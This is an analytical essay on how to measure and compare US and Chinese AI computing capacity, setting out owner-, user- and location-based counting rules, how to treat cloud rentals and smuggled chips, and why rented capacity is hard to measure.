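The practical argument for counting by owner is that purchases are better documented than rentals. Chip designers report their revenue and large buyers report their spending, but cloud companies rarely have to name their customers. For example, CoreWeave disclosed how many chips it was running at the end of 2024 and how much data-centre power it had in each quarter of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of only 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch AI also checked its figures for the chips in operation against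 CoreWeave's accounts. At typical rental prices, those chips would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

Use is often harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which uses an undisclosed share of its parent's chips. But much of the extra difficulty depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of the data centres it rents, which allowed Epoch AI to estimate OpenAI's use at between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100e. If ByteDance published the same figure, analysts could make a similar estimate for its rentals.

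Sales records do not always show who the final owner is. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its most recent financial year, but Nvidia attributed 76% of the data-centre revenue from these customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia has to estimate such indirect sales from purchase orders and other evidence.

Megaspeed is a more troubling example. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Sales records show that Megaspeed bought the chips, but not where the remaining 50,000 or so are.

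This argument is weakest for smuggled chips. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate are about 1.3 million H100e apart, more than its total for chips that China bought officially or made itself. Tracing sales works well for official purchases, but those may be little more than half of what Chinese companies own.

### One owner for each chip

A chip usually has one owner, even though it may serve several customers in a day, so counting by owner avoids counting it twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) applies the same principle to Nvidia chips, crediting each cluster to its owner or operator and not again to the tenants.

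Comparisons with China risk counting the same chips twice. ChinaTalk puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, including rentals. If an analyst compares that figure with Epoch AI's totals for American companies, the Oracle chips that ByteDance rents appear in both. The mistake is easy to miss because both sources use the same unit.

However, this argument only supports using one rule throughout. A user-based count can also avoid double counting if its compiler subtracts each rented chip from the owner's country when adding it to the user's. A data centre can also have more than one owner. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. This doesn't affect a national total if all the owners are American, but a compiler would need another rule for a data centre with Chinese and Malaysian owners.

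### The owner's power over the chips

Supporters of an owner-based count can also point out that the owner decides who can use a chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. The owner moved a lot of compute from its own AI work to a competitor's, while the ownership totals stayed the same. Oracle's reported cancellation of Tencent's lease suggests that owners have similar power over Chinese customers.

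This is a good reason to treat owned and rented chips differently, but it does not justify counting rented chips as zero. During a lease, the tenant decides which models to train on the chips, and it keeps the results if the lease ends.

Ownership also does not guarantee use. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so if Chinese companies own the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong, an owner-based count would add about 600,000 H100e to China's total, even though developers on the mainland would not yet have gained any computing power. That addition is more than half of Epoch AI's count for the whole country at the end of 2025.

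### The same rule for every country

Epoch AI leaves rentals out for everyone, not just China, so the rule also has odd results for American AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Anthropic alone was using roughly as much compute as all Chinese companies officially owned. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so by ownership both would probably rank below the carmaker Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

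The reverse happens at Google, which owned around 5 million H100e while Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. Ownership is a poor measure of what a particular developer can train or serve.

In national totals, counting chips by owner leaves out far more of China's usable compute than of America's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from American companies, so their chips stay in the American total whether an analyst counts by owner or by user. ByteDance and Tencent rent from American, British and other foreign companies, so an owner-based count leaves the chips they use abroad out of the Chinese total.

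A defender of the owner-based count could reply that the figures should show this, since Chinese developers depend on foreign companies for those chips and American developers mostly do not. That is convincing if the question is who owns the hardware, but the figures are a misleading guide to how large a model ByteDance could train this year.

Counting chips by owner also requires assigning each owner to the right country. Epoch AI's Chinese category covers companies based in mainland China, so it leaves out a cloud company registered in Singapore even if people in China ultimately control it. A comparison could instead classify owners by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS does, but shell companies can make the parent hard to find. Most of the smaller foreign operators that rent to Chinese companies would probably fall into Epoch AI's "Other" category, which holds roughly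 a quarter of all Nvidia compute and has no full breakdown by company or country.

Epoch AI considers both chip ownership and chip use important to how AI develops, so it launched a separate dataset on chip users on 9 September 2026. So far the dataset covers only five developers, all American. *AI Chip Users* (2026) includes the leading Chinese developers in its intended scope and attributes their absence mainly to the research being unfinished. Epoch AI therefore has an estimate of the chips that Chinese companies own, but not yet of the chips they use, including those they rent.

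## The case for counting chips by user and putting rentals in

Two analysts have tried to count the chips that Chinese companies use, including those they rent abroad. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote ChinaTalk's estimate, defines China's compute as the chips inside China plus the chips it can access remotely in other countries. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) starts with the compute that China owns and adds rentals, so readers can see the two amounts separately.

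### The argument from capability

Neither writer sets out the argument in full. It has three premises:

1. A comparison of national compute should show what each country's developers can build and run.
2. What developers can build and run depends on the chips they use, whoever owns them.
3. A rented chip performs the same operations as an owned chip of the same model.

If all three are true, China's total should include the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

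The second premise is the least controversial. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives much the same reason for tracking use.

Employees of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions since 2019, made a practical case for the third premise. According to ForkLog, they told the Financial Times that iFlytek could not buy chips but rented access to Nvidia's A100s. They said renting was expensive, but that long-term use was in effect the same as ownership. The employees were anonymous and talking about renting in general, not only from foreign clouds. Distance, data laws and the risk of losing access could make a chip abroad less useful than one at home, which would be a reason to give rented chips less weight, but not to ignore them.

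Whether to accept the first premise depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst studying who controls the hardware can reject that premise, accept the other two and leave rentals out.

Counting chips by user also suits individual developers better than countries. No Chinese company can use all of China's chips for one training run, so the national total is a poor guide to the largest model any of them could train. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* accepts part of this point, acknowledging that a single total is an incomplete measure. The article was a reply to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had argued that China already has enough compute to build the most advanced models.

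Supporters of a user-based count can also argue that the same rule should apply to American and Chinese companies. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, so the comparison makes sense only if rented chips count toward the company that uses them. By the same rule, the chips ByteDance rents should count as ByteDance's compute.

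Counting chips by user and including rentals changes the comparison. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Chinese companies officially owned about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI used. Adding smuggled chips brings China roughly level with OpenAI, and ChinaTalk's total, which also includes rentals, is about 60% higher than OpenAI's.

### Training compute already works this way

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a familiar measure of AI progress. Analysts who group it by country normally use the developer's country. In an analysis of data up to January 2025, Epoch AI labelled a model "Developed in China" if at least one of its developers was headquartered there. It found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown about 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere.

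This rule applies regardless of where a model is trained or who owns the chips. If Alibaba trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the model's training compute counts as Chinese, but the chips do not appear under China in Epoch AI's ownership data. An analyst comparing the two datasets could therefore find Chinese models that seem too large for the chips China owns.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) follows a similar rule, assigning each system to the location of its authors' main organisation. The rules differ mainly in how they treat joint projects. Epoch AI labels a model Chinese even if only one of several partners is Chinese. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides a joint model's compute equally between the countries involved, so that the compute is counted only once.

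This precedent is useful, but it does not settle how to count chips. A model has an identifiable developer, so it is natural to credit the developer's country, and none of these compilers was trying to decide how to count cloud rentals. Training compute also measures work already done, whereas a national chip total measures capacity at a point in time. Training compute leaves out inference and the experiments that never lead to a published model.

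### Counting rentals and restricting them

The argument for counting rentals is different from the argument for restricting them, though both assume that renting gives a company much the same thing as buying. Tan says the main rationale for restrictions is consistency, because it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over a network.

However, the case for restrictions also depends on their consequences. Tan's objections include possible retaliation by Beijing, the loss of a threat that Washington can carry out only once, and the cost to cloud companies of checking their customers. None of these affects how many chips Chinese companies are using today, so someone could want the rentals to stay legal and still count them in the Chinese total. Zakaria, for example, wants the US government to be able to see what cloud companies do for Chinese customers,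 even if it does not obstruct that business.

The American rule of November 2026 also covers fewer rentals than a user-based count would. For example, it does not restrict a Chinese start-up that trains a model on 500 rented chips in Texas, but a user-based count would include those chips.

### Used, reserved or available

Taken literally, Zakaria's definition covers every chip that a foreign provider would rent to a Chinese customer, but the calculation is narrower. Zakaria estimates a range for each of several known projects, adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres from tender documents and press reports, and then applies a multiplier for undiscovered access. The result is mostly an estimate of capacity that Chinese companies have secured. But Zakaria also writes that American customers could presumably use the remotely accessible part of China's compute. That is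 true of chips on the open market, but not of a cluster reserved for ByteDance.

King's lower bound is the capacity that Chinese companies reportedly rent. The upper bound is the capacity that is commercially available, which King estimates by taking the chips sold worldwide and subtracting sales to China, the chips of companies that do not rent any out, and the compute that American AI developers use. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower one, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one if the press reports are accurate.

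Available capacity is useful as an upper limit, but it cannot serve as a national total. A chip that a Chinese company could rent tomorrow is equally available to companies in India or Brazil, so every country could count it.

Counting only the chips that are working at a given moment would be too strict, because idle chips still affect what a developer could do next month, and American companies have them too. Nick Corvino, who made ChinaTalk's second estimate by adding up the workloads that Chinese AI companies have to run, assumes that only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any time. The rest are in transit, in new clusters that are still starting up, idle between training runs or in reserve for future demand. He assumes that only 55% of the chips installed for inference are busy, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity free for peaks.

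Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes a middle position, counting a chip as used if it is operational and available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle. This also seems the best rule for a national total. The rule treats rented and owned chips alike and leaves out the H200s held up in Hong Kong until someone can run them.

The rule also needs a way to handle short rentals. A company that rents 1,200 chips for one month has used an average of 100 over the year. Epoch AI does something similar when it estimates a developer's compute from its cloud spending:

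average H100e rented = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

For Anthropic at the end of 2024, estimated spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year and an estimated price of $1.95 an hour give about 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the formula gives 1.64 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's main estimate of 1.74 million. The formula counts all the capacity the customer pays for, whether busy or idle.

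The total should exclude contracted capacity until the chips are running. Under this rule, INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would count now, while those that Nscale has reportedly promised Tencent in Indonesia would count from 2027 at the earliest. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle would never have counted. Neither Zakaria nor King gives a rule for when a reserved chip enters the total.

### Customers outside China

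ByteDance has a large business outside China, so it may use some of the chips it rents abroad to recommend videos to TikTok users in Brazil or Indonesia. Zakaria deducts nothing for this, although ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor is the biggest variable in the remote-access estimate. Corvino's estimate also includes some foreign demand, such as that from the many people abroad who use DeepSeek on Chinese servers.

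Including these chips is consistent with how analysts treat American companies. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and Epoch AI counts all the compute OpenAI devotes to them, wherever they live. Another reason to include the chips is that a company renting them to serve foreign customers can often move some of those chips to research or training when it needs to, and can spend the revenue on developing better models.

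That reason is weaker for chips that a company needs permanently for its existing products. Epoch AI tries to exclude such chips from its estimates for the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. It cites third-party estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. ByteDance may divide its compute similarly, but it has not published a breakdown.

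Whether to count the chips that run TikTok's and Instagram's recommendations depends on what the analyst is comparing. A comparison of AI research at ByteDance and at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI laboratory, should exclude them. A comparison of whole countries can include them, but it would be a mistake to remove TikTok's chips from the Chinese total while leaving Instagram's in the American one.

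Including overseas business is harder to justify if the question is how much AI the Chinese population or government can use. A chip that serves TikTok users in Brazil doesn't let more people in China use a chatbot, unless ByteDance can reassign it. To answer this question, an analyst would need to know what the tenant runs on the chip, as well as who owns and rents it.

Sometimes another company runs a developer's model, as when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers. OpenAI used to receive a share of the revenue, but it may not have been able to use those chips for research. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so it counts such chips for Anthropic, which pays for the compute, but tries not to count them for OpenAI, which did not pay. This choice can change either company's estimate by around 10% to 25%.

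A similar test would keep a lot of foreign compute out of the Chinese total. DeepSeek publishes its models, and companies outside China can download them and run them on their own chips. DeepSeek doesn't pay for or control those chips, so they are not Chinese compute, even though they run a Chinese model.

### Foreign subsidiaries

Alibaba reportedly uses chips in Malaysia through a Singapore shell company. Counting by the tenant's place of registration would assign these chips to Singapore, which would defeat the purpose of counting by user. Zakaria refers to "China-headquartered firms" but does not explain how to treat their subsidiaries abroad.

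The obvious solution is to assign each user to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as BIS does. Epoch AI in effect does the same for American companies when it lists Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, among US-based developers. By the same reasoning, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would count as Chinese.

Counting chips by user requires an ownership threshold for partly owned companies. Tan expects that a restriction on Entity List companies would also cover their majority-owned subsidiaries, and a statistical rule could use the same 50% threshold. If ByteDance sold TikTok's American business and kept only a minority stake, the chips that serve TikTok's American users would then count as American.

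The headquarters test works less well for a company that moves. A start-up with all its engineers in Beijing could transfer its headquarters to Singapore, and its chips would no longer count toward the Chinese total even though its work had not changed. For the capability argument, where the models' developers work may matter more than where the parent company is headquartered. That information is harder to find, especially for a large company with research teams in several countries.

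### Foreign tenants inside China

A user-based count should also deduct the chips in China that foreign companies rent. Epoch AI applies this principle to companies by not crediting Google DeepMind with the Google chips that Anthropic rents. Zakaria, however, counts all the chips in China without this deduction.

The effect may be small. *"Experts" wrong again*, a newsletter post by kdwalmsley, claims that global technology companies are renting China's surplus data-centre capacity. This is weak evidence and hard to reconcile with the reported shortage of AI chips in China, though some older or poorly located data centres could still have spare capacity.

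The deduction should apply only to companies that rent the chips themselves. When someone in Germany asks DeepSeek's chatbot a question, DeepSeek decides which model to run and what else to do with the chips, so they still count as Chinese compute.

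## The case for counting by location, or for publishing several figures

A location-based count puts the chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia into the Malaysian total. The best-known comparison of American and Chinese compute, 75% against 15%, is location-based, although people often quote it as a measure of ownership.

### What the host country controls

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI data centres on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them. A government can pass laws about data centres abroad, but it may struggle to enforce them, and other governments may object. At home, it could require operators to verify who the developer is when a customer's programs and data reach the data centre, keep records for the government and turn away customers who break the rules. A host government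 can also tax the site, cut off its electricity or seize the servers.

Malaysia has much of this power over Chinese rentals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses Epoch AI's records of individual data centres and finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute at sites with links to Chinese tenants. Epoch AI tracks only some of the world's data centres, so the true share may be lower.

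However, most of these powers only let the host stop others from using the chips. Malaysia doesn't gain an AI developer when ByteDance trains a model in Johor. Malaysia also has to consider its relations with Washington. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, that the United States has made trade deals conditional on partners aligning with its export controls, and they cite a 2025 agreement with Malaysia. A government that seized an American company's servers would probably have trouble buying more.

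Location matters most for estimating what compute China could still use after a complete break with other countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that restrictions on cloud services would leave Chinese developers with the compute in China and perhaps some in friendly countries. For that scenario, the number of chips in China is a better starting point than the total that Chinese companies own or rent.

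### Counting supercomputers

The 75% and 15% figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They are the approximate US and Chinese shares of the 16-bit performance in the paper's dataset in March 2025. The researchers searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for large systems of AI chips, each on a single campus. A system qualified if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. Epoch AI maintains the dataset.

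The dataset assigns each system to the country where it is located, but the paper warns that location does not determine who owns a system or who can use it. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and does so unevenly, with about half of Meta's capacity included but none of Apple's. China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%, and the researchers do not know whether the peak was real. They still consider the overall distribution representative because they checked it against other data.

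The gap also depends on the unit. In H100e, the American systems total 850,000 and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The conversion counts a chip that cannot calculate in 8 bits at about half its value in a 16-bit comparison, and the Chinese systems in the dataset apparently contain more such chips.

Later writers often drop these qualifications. Goujon and colleagues write that the United States "held" 75% of global AI compute, treating a sample as the world total and location as something like ownership. Federal Reserve staff (2026) are more careful. They treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they have too little information.

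### Counting cloud regions and imports

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed the places where customers could rent AI chips from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, groups of linked data centres near a particular city. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered at least one of the Nvidia models they looked for.

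China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most regions in China offered the V100, which dates from 2017.

The census cannot provide national totals because it counts cloud regions rather than chips. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would supply it. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs and smaller cloud companies. It lists only one region in Malaysia, offering V100s, so it is of little use for assessing the sites in Johor today.

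A location-based count needs a rule for Hong Kong, which the researchers list separately from mainland China. The roughly 600,000 H200s held up there would count as Chinese only if the count included Hong Kong with the mainland.

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, put the American share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. This method doesn't require companies to announce their clusters, but inaccurate customs declarations would distort the results.

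Those declarations can conflict. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records could count about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

Even accurate import records don't show who uses the chips. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import far more AI chips than their economies' size would suggest. A ranking by location would make them look like major AI powers, although much of the hardware serves foreign customers.

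### China's official totals

China publishes its computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official total as 788 EFLOPS of 16-bit performance by June 2025. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of that year and 2,782 by 2028. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a much higher ministry target, but this is a brief item on a small news site and needs confirmation.

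An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it is easy to convert the official total:

788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 796,000 H100s

This figure is not in H100e, which uses 8-bit performance where a chip supports it. If none of the Chinese chips could calculate in 8 bits, the same hardware would come to only about 398,000 H100e. Tao also does not list the chips or sites behind the total, so a reader cannot tell whether all the chips are running or how many are old. Epoch AI's ownership data, by contrast, starts in 2022.

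Comparing the official total with the supercomputer dataset would be worse. The American systems in that dataset add up to 910 EFLOPS, but they are a sample covering 10% to 20% of capacity, so the comparison would make China look almost level with the United States. Pilz and colleagues suggest multiplying by five to ten, which gives about 4,600 to 9,100 EFLOPS for the United States and 950 to 1,900 for China. The official Chinese total is slightly below the Chinese range, so it is plausible as a rough figure but does not support a claim of parity.

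### One cluster under each rule

Suppose an American company owns a cluster of 100,000 H100e in Malaysia and leases all of it to a Chinese company. Tencent's cancelled lease from Oracle would have looked much like this.

| Rule | United States | Malaysia | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| By location | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| By user | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
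| By owner, with rentals added to China | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The rule in the last row counts the cluster twice. The other three each count it once, but their totals change after different events. If the American company cancels the lease and rents the cluster to a customer in Japan, only the user-based totals change. If it sells the cluster to a Malaysian company and the lease continues, only the owner-based totals change. If it moves the servers to Virginia and keeps the same tenant, only the location-based totals change, even though the move also takes the chips outside the scope of the November 2026 rule.

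An analyst can get from an owner-based total to a user-based one with a simple formula:

compute used = compute owned + compute rented from foreign owners − compute rented out to foreign users

In the example, China owns no compute and rents 100,000 H100e. The United States owns 100,000 H100e and rents out all of it, so its user-based total is zero.

### How rentals change the US–China ratio

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute, or about 14.2 million. CoreWeave and xAI owned roughly 1.5 million more, which brings the American total to about 15.7 million. This is a low estimate because it includes only seven companies.

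For China, the table starts with the 1.16 million H100e that companies bought officially or that Chinese firms made. It then adds about 1 million for rentals, in line with ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate, and finally 660,000 for smuggled chips, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

| What the totals include | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, without smuggling | 15.7 | 1.16 | 13.5 to 1 |
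| Rentals added to China | 15.7 | 2.16 | 7.3 to 1 |
| Rentals added to China and deducted from the United States | 14.7 | 2.16 | 6.8 to 1 |
| The same, with smuggled chips added to China | 14.7 | 2.82 | 5.2 to 1 |

Adding rentals to China nearly halves the ratio. Deducting them from the United States makes little further difference, because 1 million H100e is a small part of the American total. The third row also deducts too much, since it assumes that American companies own every chip that Chinese companies rent, when some belong to non-American companies such as Indosat, Datasection and Nscale.

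The size of the rentals affects the ratio much more than the deduction does. If rentals were half as large, the ratio in the second row would be 9.5 to 1, and if they were twice as large, it would be 5 to 1. An analyst who wants a more accurate ratio should improve the rental estimate before correcting for double counting.

### When adding rentals is double counting

Adding a rented chip to China's total double counts it only if the same comparison also includes the chip in another country's total. An owner-based table of the whole world already includes every foreign-owned chip in another country's total, so adding any that China rents would double count them.

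In a comparison of only China and the United States, the problem arises only with American-owned chips. The chips that INF Tech uses in Jakarta belong to an Indonesian company and are not in the American total, so an analyst can add them to China's total without deducting anything from the American one.

The overlap changes if the American total counts chips by location. That total excludes Oracle's chips in Malaysia, so adding them to China's total would not count them twice. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Texas would appear in both totals. The comparison would still be lopsided, because it would credit China, but not the United States, with chips abroad.

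The third row of the table removes the double counting, but it is not a full user-based ratio because it deducts only Chinese rentals from the American total. A full user-based count would also deduct the chips that American cloud companies rent to customers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, and add those that American developers rent from foreign owners.

In principle, smuggled and rented chips do not overlap, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that reach China. But one analyst might count Megaspeed's missing chips as smuggled while another counts them as part of the company's rental capacity, so anyone combining two estimates should check how each counts Megaspeed's chips.

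### Publishing several figures

The ratios above all describe the same two countries at about the same time, which is a good reason to publish owned, located and rented compute side by side. Epoch AI comes closest to doing this. It publishes separate estimates of chip sales, owners, users and, since October 2026, imports, although its user data does not yet cover Chinese developers.

ChinaTalk publishes a combined total and the share that comes from rentals, so readers can subtract the rentals. In its November 2026 model, that share is about a fifth, but a week earlier ChinaTalk had put it at two-fifths. A rental figure should therefore have its own date and range, even when it appears next to a better-documented ownership figure.

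Each figure should also be labelled with its unit. Epoch AI's ownership data gives China just over 5% of the world's compute in H100e, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same database by measuring electrical power in gigawatts. Measuring in gigawatts gives more weight to chips that use more power per operation.

Publishing several figures would let people quote whichever one suits them, as they already can by choosing between publications. A defender of the export controls could quote 13.5 to 1, and someone who wants tighter controls could quote 5.2 to 1. Putting the figures in a shared table would at least let readers see that there was a choice.

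Separate national totals would still not show how much American-owned compute in Malaysia serves Chinese companies. To measure that, analysts need a list of clusters with the owner, location and tenant of each, and they could calculate any of the totals from the same list. The supercomputer dataset already records owners and locations. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report on their largest systems and total infrastructure, but those reports would also have to name the tenants.

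## Why the rented amount is hard to measure

Every company that rents out chips knows how many it has rented and who pays for them, but few publish this information, and no government appears to have published a total. BIS did not quantify the computing power involved when it announced its November 2026 rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The rule also does not define "remote access", as WilmerHale points out, so there is no official description of what a total should include.

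### Customers' nationality

Cloud companies do not publish breakdowns of their customers by nationality. American accounting standards require a listed company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but let it withhold the name. Even a huge lease falls below that level at a large provider. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle would have cost about $1.4 billion a year, less than 3% of Oracle's revenue. A lease that size would make up most of a small provider's revenue, but readers might still not learn who the customer was. Nscale did not name ByteDance, and Datasection still does not name the company behind its largest orders.

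A breakdown by nationality could also mislead unless the provider traced who owns each customer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, for example, is registered in Singapore but belongs to Alibaba. BIS now expects ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the November rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in the National Law Review.

### Billing addresses

Chip sellers know where they send their bills, but the chips may go to another country. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore because it invoiced customers there, but goods shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2%. An analyst who used the 18% figure to estimate the chips in Singapore would have been too high by a factor of at least nine.

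Nvidia's latest accounts sort customers by headquarters, which makes buyers easier to identify but does not show where the chips are or who uses them. For example, Nvidia sold the chips in INF Tech's racks to Aivres, a Californian company, but the racks are in Jakarta and the user is in Shanghai.

Server makers could trace the hardware one step further, but they do not have to share what they know. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack in a Shanghai company's loan documents. A public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm. Gigabyte cited company policy and declined to tell Bloomberg when it had sold the rack or to whom (The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). That rack had reached China, so it was not rented abroad, but anyone tracing a rented rack in Malaysia would face the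 same refusal.

### Resale

If a Chinese company rents through a Japanese reseller, the cloud company's records may show only a Japanese customer. The reseller knows who its own customer is, but that customer may be another reseller.

Resale can also make the total too high. Suppose an owner rents 1,000 chips to a reseller, which rents all of them to a Chinese company. If both report 1,000 chips rented out, a survey of providers would count 2,000. The surveyor would have to ask each provider how much of its capacity it had rented from someone else, and subtract that.

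The November rule covers access through intermediaries but sets no standard method for counting capacity that passes through several companies, because BIS designed it to control sales, not to produce statistics.

### Contracts, installed chips and chips in use

A newspaper may report what a company has agreed to pay, how many chips a provider has ordered, or how many are running, and these stages can be years apart. A contract signed today may cover chips that Nvidia has not yet made, and the customer may cancel before they arrive.

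Estimating the number of chips rented from the amount spent requires a price, and reported prices vary widely. The B300 rental index was $7.72 per chip per hour in October 2026, while the reported terms of Tencent's lease imply about $1.60. A customer that spends $1 billion a year could rent about 15,000 chips at the first price and about 71,000 at the second. A contract's value is therefore a poor guide to the number of chips it covers unless the chip model, the contract's length and any discount are also known.

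Installed chips may also be idle, so a count of them can be much higher than the number in use. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported on more than 12,000 Nvidia chips whose operators had left monitoring software open to the internet. Nearly 60% were idle when Lava checked, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava cautioned that this snapshot did not represent the industry, and operators who leave their monitors exposed may well be unusual in other ways.

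### Which office, and for what purpose

ByteDance's engineers in Beijing and Singapore could use the same rented cluster through the same account, and the provider would see one customer. The provider could check the IP addresses they connect from, but Lava warned that these are not definitive evidence of location, since a user can route traffic through another country.

The provider may not know the purpose of the work either. It can often guess from the pattern of use, because training keeps a large block of chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day. But a customer can switch the same chips between the two tasks.

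BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, from the new licence requirement. ByteDance could therefore rent chips without a licence to recommend TikTok videos, but might need one to train a language model on the same chips. A total compiled from licences would leave out the exempt chips and would depend on what tenants told their providers about their work.

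### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The reported dealings between Alibaba and Megaspeed are unusually well documented because journalists have obtained company filings, customs data and internal records. These sources still do not show how many chips Alibaba has rented.

The relationship began in 2022, when Nvidia introduced Alibaba to the businesswoman who later founded Megaspeed, according to a report by The Information cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The plan was for Alibaba to rent computing power on chips owned by a separate company, and Megaspeed became that company. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and has belonged to Swiftdata, a Singaporean company, since November 2023.

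Apex's link to Alibaba is easy to find in Singapore's company register. Its immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding. But according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Apex's accounts describe its business only as "providing procurement activities" and do not mention AI chips.

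The next link is a service agreement between Apex and Megaspeed, dated 8 January 2024. Singaporean filings record the agreement but not its purpose. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for renting AI computing power. On 18 June Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Malaysian records show that Speedmatrix also pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex, and that the pledge was still active in November 2026.

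An observer in Malaysia would therefore see a local company pledging its servers to a Singaporean one, which looks like an ordinary secured loan. The Financial Times called the arrangement a loan, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal*, but Bloomberg's source compared it to a deposit from a future tenant. The distinction affects the count because a loan doesn't necessarily give the lender any right to use the chips.

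Swiftdata is harder to trace. When a reporter visited its registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm seemed to occupy the premises, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The register lists Megaspeed's legal owner but does not show who supplied the money or made the decisions.

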